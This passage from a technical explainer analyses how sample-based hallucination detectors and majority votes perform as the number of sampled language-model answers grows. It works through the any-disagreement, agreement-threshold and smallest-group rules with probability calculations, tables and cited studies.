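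The two figures are compatible because a false minority answer should get a reward of 0 even when the majority answer is also false. Suppose the right answer is 3, the most common answer is 5, and the other answers are 7, 8 and 9. The vote picks a false answer, but 7, 8 and 9 still correctly get a reward of 0.

At least 90% of the minority samples were false, which we can work out from the 8% of rewards that were wrong. Each wrong reward was either a 1 for a false majority sample or a 0 for a true minority sample. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the samples on average, so 83.4% were minority samples. Even if all the wrong rewards went to true minority samples, only 8/83.4, or 9.6%, of the minority samples were true.

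But nearly all of the model's answers to these problems were false. In a separate test at a lower temperature, its average accuracy was 12.9%, so a detector that flagged every sample would have had a precision of about 87%. Zuo and colleagues point out that the rewards can be more accurate when the model is weaker, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and its wrong answers vary more. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence that minority answers are more likely than others to be false.

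*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related method. The majority answer was right on only 16.56% of the AIME 2024 problems and 20.00% of the AIME 2025 problems, but 71.71% and 73.33% of the rewards were correct. The wrong rewards come from both false majority samples and true minority ones. Wrong rewards are more common here, so they set a much looser upper limit on how many minority samples were right.

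### When the right answer loses the vote

A right answer can lose the vote because of an unlucky draw or because the model gives a wrong answer more often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a vote among three samples still picks the wrong one about 35% of the time. Taking more samples makes this loss rarer, but it makes a loss more likely if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that whenever some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

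Both kinds of loss occur on ordinary factual questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) drew 30 samples per TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the model's errors by how its answers were distributed. In the first category, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. In the second, a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. In the third, the model gave more than ten different answers, and the right one was sometimes among them. Flagging the least common answer as false could flag the right one in the first and third categories.

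In the same study, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations chose among the 30 answers. For some types of error, it chose the right answer 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the usual methods, including a majority vote. It sometimes found a right answer that the vote had rejected. A black-box detector cannot use this method because it has no access to the activations.

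Minority answers exist only where samples disagree, and models tend to be less accurate on those questions. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each four-option question in a general-knowledge test ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows the results for two models as rounded percentages of all questions. When the samples were split, the study counted the most common choice as right even if the right option only tied for first.

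| Model and temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Split, top choice right | Split, top choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70b, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70b, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% |

At temperature 0.3, the smaller model's most common answer was right on 73% of the questions it answered consistently, but on only a third of the questions where its answers split. On the other two-thirds of the split questions, the right option was either a minority answer or never sampled. A model's overall accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate how often its minority answers are false.

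The smallest-group rule can flag very few of the larger model's answers. At temperature 0.3, the model's samples were split on only 2% of the questions, while it was consistently wrong on 18%, so most of its errors came with little or no disagreement to detect.

### Hard science questions

The clearest evidence against the rule comes from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from two small models. A majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single random sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B (95% confidence interval 49.5% to 63.6%) and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B (59.1% to 71.7%). Before analyzing 151 of the questions, he predicted a rate of at least 33%, and both models exceeded it on those questions.

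These percentages also show how often the right answer was in the minority. Voting lowers accuracy on a question only when the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. For example, if 20 of the 64 samples are right and 30 agree on one wrong answer, a random sample is right 31% of the time but the vote is wrong, so accuracy falls from 31% to 0. Apart from a few ties, the right answer was therefore a minority answer on 112 of the 198 questions for Qwen and on 130 for Llama.

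Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. A correct answer that loses the vote usually has less than half the samples, which limits the loss on any one question; the largest was 47 points. A correct answer can also win with well under half the samples, which raises accuracy on that question to 100%. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

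High agreement didn't make the majority answer reliable either. Bahuguna sorted the questions by the agreement share of the most common answer.

| Agreement share of the most common answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: answer right | Llama: questions | Llama: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

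If the shares were calibrated, the answers in the bottom row would be right at least 75% of the time. But Qwen's were right about half the time, and Llama's were no more accurate than its answers with low agreement. Bahuguna considers the reason an open question, though the question writers made the wrong options plausible. With only three wrong options, wrong answers are also more likely to match.

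Even here, most minority samples were probably false. If each question's most common answer had a share in the middle of its range in the table, the most common answers would account for 63% of Qwen's samples and minority answers for 37%. In total, 34.2% of the samples were right, made up of about 24.6% that gave the most common answer and 9.6% that gave a minority answer. As a rough estimate, then, 26% of the minority samples were right (9.6/37) and 74% were false. With other shares within the same ranges, the proportion that were right could be anywhere from 12% to 42%. The same calculation for Llama gives about 22% right and 78% false.

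For comparison, about 61% of Qwen's samples with the most common answer were false, and a random choice among four options is false 75% of the time. Calling a minority sample false was usually correct, but mainly because most answers to these questions were wrong. The estimate doesn't separate the least common answer from other minority answers, so the precision of the smallest-group rule is unknown.

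These results come from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama's accuracy on single samples was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They may not apply to stronger models, which answer more of these questions correctly. How difficult the questions are for the particular model seems to matter. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, across several benchmarks, the share of questions with a false majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

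That study also describes how training on votes can make the problem worse. If a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards the samples that contain it and not those that contain the right answer. The wrong answer becomes more common in the next round, and the right answer may eventually disappear from the samples.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The counting argument assumes one right answer. If q different answers are right, only k − q of the k groups must be false, and the minority and majority answers can both be true. For example, "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct answers to the question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met. If eight samples name the city and two name the firm, the smallest-group rule flags the firm, even though that answer is true.

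SimpleQA uses "which city" or "which company" instead of "where" to exclude questions with more than one right answer, but a few remain. One is about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, and both 2014 and 2015 are right. Wei and colleagues estimated from a check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the set had this or another problem, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory sources.

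Questions from ordinary users are ambiguous much more often. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, are underspecified. For example, where "the new fallout game" takes place depends on when the person asked, and the answer to where the World Cup is going to be could be a country or a list of cities. Samples based on different interpretations of a question can disagree without any of them being false.

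Cole and colleagues tested whether agreement still helps when questions are ambiguous. They had Google's PaLM state its interpretation of each question before answering, then measured the share of ten samples that matched the main answer. On unambiguous questions, the share of matching samples predicted whether the main answer was right with an AUROC of 0.830. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the AUROC was 0.821 when an answer counted as right under any valid interpretation, and 0.812 when it had to fit the interpretation closest to the one the model had stated.

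Ambiguity therefore does little harm to the agreement-threshold rule, at least on this model. This result doesn't extend to the smallest-group rule, because the study graded only the main answers. For questions whose answers change over time, 35.7% of the main answers were right under some interpretation, but only 29.1% were right under the closest one. The difference of 6.6 percentage points comes from right answers to a different version of the question. Minority samples can also contain such answers, and a detector would be wrong to flag them as false.

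Filtering out ambiguous questions beforehand is difficult. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried classified 58% of the questions correctly, while labeling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may also produce several valid solutions on complex reasoning tasks. A vote then discards all but the most common one.

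Errors in an answer key can make a true majority answer look false. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. These cases were rare, and they involve agreement between different models rather than among samples from one model. They are still a reason to recheck the key when nearly all samples contradict it, before counting the minority answer as right.

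## Why do more samples catch more inconsistent answers, and at what cost?

Each extra sample may contradict the model's main answer, so a detector that looks for contradictions finds more of them as the number of samples grows. But samples sometimes contradict true answers too. The balance between catching false answers and wrongly flagging true ones depends on the rule for flagging an answer, and can be calculated with basic probability.

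The calculations use each main answer's *repeat probability* p, the chance that a new sample gives the same answer. Paraphrases put in the wrong group lower p. The calculations also assume that samples are independent for a fixed prompt, so p doesn't depend on earlier samples.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested a version of this assumption. They analyzed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition maths problems, in five separate sessions. The correlation between samples on a given problem in the same session was 0.0007, where 0 means independence. Pooled over all problems, it was 0.40, because two samples tend to be both right on an easy problem and both wrong on a hard one. Differences between problems therefore explain far more of the pooled correlation than dependence between samples does.

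### Any disagreement: one contradiction is enough

One sample repeats the main answer with probability p, and n independent samples all repeat it with probability pⁿ. The any-disagreement rule flags the answer in every other case, so

chance of a flag = 1 − pⁿ.

Unless p is exactly 1, the chance of a flag rises towards 100% as n grows. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so it applies to true answers as well. At p = 0.95, the chance is 5% with one sample, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

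Suppose a model gives 1,000 main answers of three kinds:

- 600 are true, with p = 0.95.
- 300 are false and unstable, with p = 0.5.
- 100 are false and the model always repeats them, so p = 1.

The table shows the expected results.

| Samples | False answers with a flag | True answers with a flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 30 | 38% | 83% |
| 5 | 291 | 136 | 73% | 68% |
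| 10 | 300 | 241 | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 300 | 385 | 75% | 44% |
| no limit | 300 | 600 | 75% | 33% |

Recall stops at 75% because no sample ever contradicts the 100 self-consistent errors. In general, the ceiling is 1 minus the share of false answers that have p = 1. Models do make errors that look like this. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when all eight candidates agreed on a medical answer, it was wrong 13.4% to 22.3% of the time, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that semantic entropy detected consistent errors no better than chance. But agreement among eight samples doesn't prove that p = 1. An answer with p = 0.9 matches all eight samples 43% of the time, and further samples would eventually contradict it.

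Precision keeps falling after recall has stopped rising. Going from ten samples to twenty catches less than one more false answer on average and flags another 144 true ones. Flagging answers at random would give a precision of 40%, the share of answers in this population that are false. From 28 samples on, the rule's precision is below 40%, because it flags most of the true answers and still misses every self-consistent error.

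The rule ignores when the first contradiction appears, but the earlier it appears, the more likely the main answer is to be false. The first sample contradicts 150 false answers and 30 true ones, so an answer it contradicts is false 83% of the time. The fourth sample gives the first contradiction for about 19 false answers and 26 true ones, so those answers are false only 42% of the time. When the first contradiction comes with the tenth sample, the main answer is false less than 2% of the time, because earlier samples have already flagged nearly all the unstable errors and most of the unflagged answers are true.

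A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two answers is false. The detector in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) compares each sentence it tests with one alternative, and relies on the fact that two contradictory statements can't both be true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, then gave 1960 when asked to fill in the birth date again. He was born in 1957, so both sentences were false, as they were in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. If the original was the false sentence in half of the remaining pairs, a flag on the original would be right about 82% of the time. With twenty alternatives per sentence, a single false alternative is enough to get a true original flagged.

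If the aim is instead to find questions the model sometimes answers falsely, the any-disagreement rule has a precision of 100% at every n, as long as each question has only one right answer. Its precision falls only when the aim is to judge the answer the user will read.

### The same rule in medical testing

The same arithmetic applies when doctors repeat a test and treat a single positive result as a diagnosis. Each test corresponds to one sample in a language-model detector. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the general formulas for n independent tests. The chance of missing a sick person is the product of each test's chance of missing them, and the chance of clearing a healthy person is the product of each test's chance of clearing them. Both products shrink with each added test, so the rule catches more sick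 people but clears fewer healthy ones.

They also point out that running the tests one after another and stopping at the first positive gives the same diagnoses with fewer tests. A detector can also stop at the first contradiction. It then draws (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) samples on average for an answer with p below 1, and all n for an answer with p = 1. For the 1,000 answers above, it draws an average of 6.4 samples per answer with a limit of ten and 10.3 with a limit of twenty. Most of the reduction comes from the unstable errors, which need about two samples each. Early stopping also reduces the number of samples drawn for false alarms, but the number of false alarms stays the same.

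Precision usually falls as samples are added under this rule, but it can rise. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are true and never contradicted by any sample, 100 are true and have p = 0.5, and 400 are false and have p = 0.9. The 100 might be answers to questions with two right answers, or answers that the software often groups wrongly. Recall rises from 10% with one sample to 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty, while precision rises from 44% to 63%, 72% and 78%. Precision rises because only 100 true answers can be flagged and nearly all of them are flagged within five samples, while later samples contradict more of the false answers.

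*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes this exception for medical tests. Calling a person positive if any of their repeated tests is positive tends to lower precision in most realistic cases, but it may not when repeated results on the same person are highly correlated and the correlation differs between the sick and the healthy. Here the contradictions cluster on a sixth of the true answers, which gives two samples a correlation of 0.45 among true answers and 0 among false ones. Whether precision rises or falls therefore depends on how instability is spread within each class, not only on the average instability of true and false answers.

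### Why recall rises more slowly than an average suggests

In the first population, the formula overestimates recall if we give it the average rate at which one sample contradicts a false answer. One sample contradicts 37.5% of the false answers, so the formula predicts a recall of 1 − 0.625⁵, or 90%, with five samples and 99% with ten. The actual recall is 73% with five samples and 75% with ten.

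The average rate is misleading because sampling catches the least stable errors first. The remaining errors are more stable, so the next sample catches a smaller share of them. Bay and Yearick prove the general result for the chance of at least one right answer among n samples, and the same arithmetic applies to the chance of at least one contradiction. A curve drawn from the average rate is an upper limit that the true curve reaches only if every item has the same rate.

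For three sets of false answers, the next table shows the percentage that no sample has contradicted yet. In each set, one sample contradicts half of the answers.

| Samples | p = 0.5 for every answer | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | p mostly near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 5% | 13% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1% | 6% |

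When every answer has p = 0.5, each new sample halves the number of missed errors. When p is spread evenly, the missed share is 1/(n + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many samples. The last column uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, where halving the misses takes about four times as many samples. The share of errors caught approaches 100% in all three sets as samples are added, because a negligible share of answers has p exactly equal to 1. But in the last set it rises so slowly that, with a limited number of samples, it would be hard to distinguish from a set with a lower ceiling.

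This slow decline is a power law. The missed share is roughly proportional to n^(−α), where a smaller α means a slower decline. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this law for repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty. The law doesn't require the beta distribution, but it does depend on how many items have a very small chance of success on each attempt. For a detector, those items are the false answers that the model almost always repeats.

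Repeated checking can seem to have high recall when the hardest cases are left out of the count. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran each of four versions of a hallucination checker three times on the same material. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 entries with confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Independent runs would have found 73% to 80% if every entry had been equally easy to find, so the gain is close to the theoretical maximum. But the human audit covered only questions that the checker had flagged at least once. The 59 entries therefore exclude any hallucination that every run missed, so we can't tell from these recall figures whether there is a limit to what repeated runs can find.

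### Agreement threshold: less noise around a fixed cut-off

With the right rule for combining results, three medical tests can catch more sick people than one test and also clear more healthy people. Suppose each test catches 80% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy ones. If one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, the three together catch 99% of the sick but clear only 51% of the healthy. If the diagnosis needs at least two positives, a single false positive no longer decides it, and the tests catch 90% of the sick and clear 90% of the healthy, by the formula that Böttcher and colleagues give for a majority rule.

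The agreement-threshold rule works in a similar way, because the number of contradictions it needs to flag an answer grows with the number of samples. With a cut-off of 0.7, it needs two contradictions out of five, four out of ten or seven out of twenty. The next table shows the rule's results for the first population (600 true answers with p = 0.95, 300 false with p = 0.5 and 100 false with p = 1).

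| Samples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 75% |
| 5 | 61% | 95% |
| 9 | 68% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 71% | nearly 100% |
| no limit | 75% | 100% |

As the number of samples n grows, the share that agree approaches p, the probability that any one sample agrees. The standard deviation of this share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.5 is 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty. With enough samples, unstable errors end up below the 0.7 cut-off, while true answers and self-consistent errors end up above it. With five samples, 2.3% of true answers still fall below the cut-off by chance, compared with 0.1% with ten.

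Recall doesn't rise smoothly with the number of samples. With up to three samples, a single contradiction brings the share below 0.7, so the rule is the same as the any-disagreement rule. Three contradictions among nine samples leave a share of 6/9, or 0.67, and the answer is flagged, but three among ten leave exactly 0.7, and it isn't. The tenth sample therefore lowers recall from 68% to 62%. Someone comparing two sample sizes can mistake this rounding effect for a real gain or loss.

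Loosening the cut-off for flagging an answer also raises recall, but it lowers precision. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 on a consistency score from five responses. For false answers that the models produced by recalling real associations with the subject, the loosest cut-off raised recall from 53% to 70%, but it also raised the share of true answers flagged from 28% to 42%. With equal numbers of true and false answers, precision would drop from 66% to 63%. Extra samples can improve both recall and precision at the same cut-off, provided the true and false answers lie on the right sides of it.

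AUROC can also fall as samples accumulate, even though it uses no cut-off. In the first population, the AUROC of the agreement share is 0.66 with one sample, 0.81 with five, 0.82 with ten and 0.79 with twenty, and it approaches 0.75 as the number grows further. Self-consistent errors again cause the decline. With few samples, most true answers also have perfect agreement and tie with these errors. As samples accumulate, nearly every true answer gets at least one contradiction and ranks as more suspicious than an error that the model always repeats. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that the population of questions alone sets the limiting AUROC, which can be anywhere from useless to perfect. Sawczyn and colleagues observed a similar decline on one dataset, where the AUC-PR for finding false sentences fell as they added samples.

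### When the main answer comes from the vote

All these figures apply to a main answer that was fixed before sampling. Some systems instead return the most common sample and use its share of the samples as the confidence score. Khanbayov and Kurban show that this share is too high on average for any finite number of samples, unless the model always gives the same answer. An answer can become the most common partly by chance, and the extra samples it gets by chance raise its share.

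If a model gives each of two answers to a question half the time, the more common answer's share of the samples averages 0.69 with five samples, 0.62 with ten and 0.59 with twenty. Picking the more common answer therefore overestimates its probability, which is only 0.5. A rule that flags this answer when its share is below 0.7 does so 63% of the time with five samples and 88% with twenty. An answer chosen before sampling would be flagged 81% and 94% of the time. Part of the benefit of more samples in such a system is that this bias shrinks.

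The share of matching pairs avoids the bias. In the two-answer example, two samples match half the time, so the share averages 0.5 at any sample size of two or more. But the share describes the whole distribution and doesn't identify the more common answer.

### A population in which both recall and precision fall

More samples improve the threshold rule only if the repeat probability, p, tends to be below the cut-off for false answers and above it for true ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are true with p = 0.95, 100 are true with p = 0.5, and 400 are false with p = 0.8. With the same cut-off of 0.7, the results are as follows.

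| Samples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 12% | 37% |
| 20 | 9% | 27% |
| no limit | 0% | 0% |

With five samples, the rule catches some false answers because their share happens to fall below 0.7. More samples remove these chance catches. In the limit, the rule flags exactly the 100 unstable true answers.

False answers with this much agreement are common on some hard tests. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond. In 77% of the sets from OpenAI's older model gpt-4.1, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Taking more samples would not bring these wrong answers below a cut-off of 0.7 if their true repeat probability is above it.

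A higher cut-off helps only to the extent that wrong answers differ from one another. Khanbayov and Kurban give a condition under which high agreement guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer never has more than half of the total probability of all wrong answers, its probability is at most 0.5, so any answer with a probability above 0.5 must be right. If it never has more than a third of that total, any answer with a probability above one third must be right. If a single wrong answer can have all of that total, no cut-off below 1 gives a guarantee.

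They estimated this concentration for three vision-language models, using chart questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The leading wrong answer's median share of the probability on wrong answers was between 67% and 75%, depending on the model. A cut-off set at the median would not be safe, because the leading wrong answer's share was at least that high in about half of these cases. Setting a safe cut-off also requires labeled questions similar to those the detector will be used on.

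### Smallest group: rising precision, but of what?

The smallest-group rule needs at least three samples, because two samples either agree or split evenly. With three, there is a minority answer only when they split two to one.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.25 and 0.15. An answer with probability q is the odd one out if it appears once and another answer appears twice. For the right answer, this has a probability of

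3 × 0.6 × (0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.153.

The same calculation gives 0.287 and 0.190 for the two wrong answers, which sum to 0.477. The three samples therefore split two to one 63% of the time, and the odd answer is false in 76% of those splits (0.477/0.63). In the other 37% of cases, all three agree or all three differ, and the rule flags nothing.

The next table continues the calculation. If several groups tie for smallest, the rule flags all of them, as long as another group is larger.

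| Samples | Flagged answers that are false | Chance of flagging at least one false answer | Share of all false samples that the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 48% | 40% |
| 5 | 87% | 81% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 96% | 49% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |

The first column of percentages is the precision. It rises with more samples because the order of the groups by size becomes more likely to match their order by probability. The right answer is the most probable, so its group becomes less likely to be the smallest.

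Either of the other two columns could be mistaken for recall. The chance of flagging at least one false answer rises to 100%, because with enough samples a wrong answer always appears and forms the smallest group. The share of false samples that the rule flags rises at first, since with five samples often only one wrong answer has appeared and the rule flags every sample with that answer. Later both wrong answers appear regularly, and the rule flags only the rarer one. In the limit, it flags 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, of the false samples.

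That limit can be very small when there are many possible wrong answers. If 40 wrong answers each had a probability of 1%, the rule would flag only about one fortieth of the false samples in the long run, depending on ties. Flagging every minority answer instead would eventually catch all the false samples in both examples, because the right answer has the largest group.

A third way to measure recall is to count only the answers shown to the user. If the user sees the most common answer, the smallest-group rule has a recall of exactly 0 at every n, because it flags only answers with fewer votes than another. More samples raise recall for the any-disagreement rule, up to its ceiling. For an agreement threshold, the effect depends on where the agreement on false answers lies relative to the cut-off. For the smallest-group rule, it depends on whether one counts questions, samples or answers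 shown to the user.

### When the right answer is not the most probable one

More samples help a vote only when the right answer is the most probable one. If the right answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.25 and 0.15, a vote picks the right answer 69% of the time with three samples, 76% with five and 88% with ten, with ties broken at random. If the right answer has 0.25 instead and a wrong one has 0.6, the right answer's chance of winning falls from 25% with one sample to 20% with three and 17% with five. It keeps falling towards 0 as the number of samples grows, even though, as Bay and Yearick prove, the right answer becomes almost certain to appear among them.

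The speed depends on the gap between the two most probable answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the most probable answer wins with a chance of at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2),

where m is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the most probable one. With three answers and a lead of 0.35, 100 samples guarantee a chance of 99.6%. With a lead of 0.02, the formula needs more than 18,000 samples to guarantee 95%. The guarantee is cautious, and the real chance is higher, but near-ties do take far more samples to resolve than clear leads.

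How well the smallest-group rule works depends on whether the right answer is the model's second most likely or least likely answer. For a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the table shows the percentage of flagged answers that are false when each of the three is the right one.

| Samples | Right answer has 0.6 | Right answer has 0.25 | Right answer has 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
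| 3 | 76% | 54% | 70% |
| 5 | 87% | 53% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 57% | 46% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the correct answer is the least probable one, more samples make the rule more reliably wrong. If it is the second most probable, the flags eventually become reliable because the rarest answer is false, but the rule never flags the most common answer, which is also false. With only three samples, the rule would be right more often if the correct answer were the least probable than if it were the second most probable, because the second most probable answer is the most likely to be the odd one out.

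You can't tell which case applies from how often the model is right. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give the example of a system that draws nine of 20 stored responses at random and takes a vote. Eight of the 20 are right. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The two cases look the same in a log that records only whether each response was right. The any-disagreement rule depends only on the probability that the main answer repeats, but the smallest-group rule also depends on how the wrong answers divide.

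Real datasets mix questions of both kinds, so more samples help on some and hurt on others. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) used this mixture of easy and hard questions to explain why a vote's accuracy can rise and then fall. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out how accuracy can change with the number of samples when questions have two answers. In one of his examples, the model answers correctly with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. A single sample is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 63% with a vote among five, but is only 61% with 21 and returns to 60% as the number of samples grows. The early gain comes from the easy questions, where the vote soon becomes almost always right. The hard questions cause the later loss because 0.3 is closer to an even split, so the vote needs more samples to become almost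 always wrong.

Other populations produce curves that dip first and then recover, and some curves change direction infinitely often. Liu also proves that data with a fixed number of samples per question determine how accurate a vote would be only up to that number of samples. Two populations can produce the same data but differ in vote accuracy when more samples are drawn. Adding more questions makes the known part of the curve more precise without extending it.

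## What do experiments show as the number of samples rises?

The calculations above start from known repeat probabilities, but nobody knows these in advance for real answers, so researchers vary the number of samples and measure how well a detector works. Manakul and colleagues did this for SelfCheckGPT, as did Sawczyn and colleagues for FactSelfCheck. Three other studies tested different designs. *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used agreement among samples to label the training data for a detector called PINOSE. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on comparisons between samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen detectors, several based on semantic entropy.

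| Test | Source of the answers | Samples | Measure | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | GPT-3 | up to 20 | rank correlation with human labels | agreement threshold, with no threshold set |
| Sawczyn and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B | 1 to 20 | AUC-PR | agreement threshold, with no threshold set |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1 to 9 | detection performance on Google search questions | agreement threshold of one half, used to label training data |
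| Urlana and colleagues | six models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters | 3 to 10 | F1, balanced accuracy, AUROC | agreement threshold, with a learned cut-off |
| Pawar and colleagues | not named for the text datasets | 3 to 20 | AUROC | none, because most of the scores rate the whole question |

None of the five varied the number of samples for the any-disagreement rule or the smallest-group rule, so their curves apply mainly to detectors that use the agreement share or a similar measure.

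### The first few samples bring most of the gain

Manakul and colleagues ranked their 238 GPT-3 passages by average suspicion score and compared this ranking with one based on human labels, which scored each sentence 0 if it was accurate, 0.5 if partly false and 1 if entirely made up. The rank correlation rose smoothly with more samples, but each extra sample added less. With ChatGPT as the judge, the prompt score had a correlation of 76.4 with four samples and 78.3 with twenty, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings. With 238 passages, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so we can't tell from these data exactly where the gains end.

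The comparison method mattered more than the number of samples. Four samples with the prompt score (76.4) did better than twenty with the entailment score (73.8) or the unigram score (64.9). Even with the older GPT-3 as the judge, four samples gave 74.7. Using four samples instead of twenty also reduces the number of questions for the judge from 38,160 to 7,632.

The scores based on counting words needed the most samples before they leveled off. If a correct but uncommon word appears in a fifth of all samples, it has a 41% chance of being absent from the first four, which makes it look as rare as an invented word. With twenty samples, that chance falls to 1%. A judge that compares meanings can recognize the same fact in other words, so it depends less on seeing each word often.

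Sawczyn and colleagues repeated the test on the same passages, using Llama 3.1 70B to extract and compare facts. The AUC-PR of both FactSelfCheck and SelfCheckGPT rose steeply up to five samples and then only slightly up to twenty, both for finding false sentences and for finding true ones. Random variation in the share of samples that agree on a fact accounts for a curve of this shape. For a fact that appears in half of all samples, the standard deviation of that share is 0.50 with one sample, 0.22 with five and 0.11 with twenty.

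PINOSE also improved steadily, but it uses its samples before it receives the question to be checked. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B invent questions, answer each one several times, and judge every pair of answers as consistent, inconsistent or neutral. An answer was labeled "true" if most of its comparisons with the others were judged consistent, and "false" if most were judged inconsistent. In the station example, each sample with 1874 matches five of the nine others, so it is labeled "true". The three samples with 1878 each match only two others and the one with 1921 matches none, so all four are labeled "false".

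A probe, a small network that predicts the label from the model's internal activations, was trained on 20,000 labeled answers. Its performance on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose smoothly as the number of answers per invented question went from one to nine. Running the judge several times on each pair also helped, and seven runs worked best. The full version had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment score with nine samples.

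In use, the probe needs only one answer and takes about 0.02 seconds per question instead of 2.5, but it needs access to the model's activations, so it isn't a black-box method. Its curve measures something different from the others because the extra samples improved the training labels. A probe can average out some label errors over thousands of examples, while a detector that judges one answer from its own samples can't.

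### A dataset where more samples lowered the score

Sawczyn and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their dataset FavaMultiSamples, where the AUC-PR for finding false sentences fell as the number of samples rose from one to twenty. They built the dataset from 460 answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to varied requests for information. Of its 5,660 sentences, 21.7% are false, compared with 73% in the GPT-3 biographies.

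They suggest that the lower scores may reflect better calibration. In their account, a detector with few samples counts normal variation as hallucination and gives scores that are too high, while more samples make its scores more conservative. But AUC-PR depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if using few samples raised every score by the same amount. The explanation works only if using few samples raises some sentences' scores more than others.

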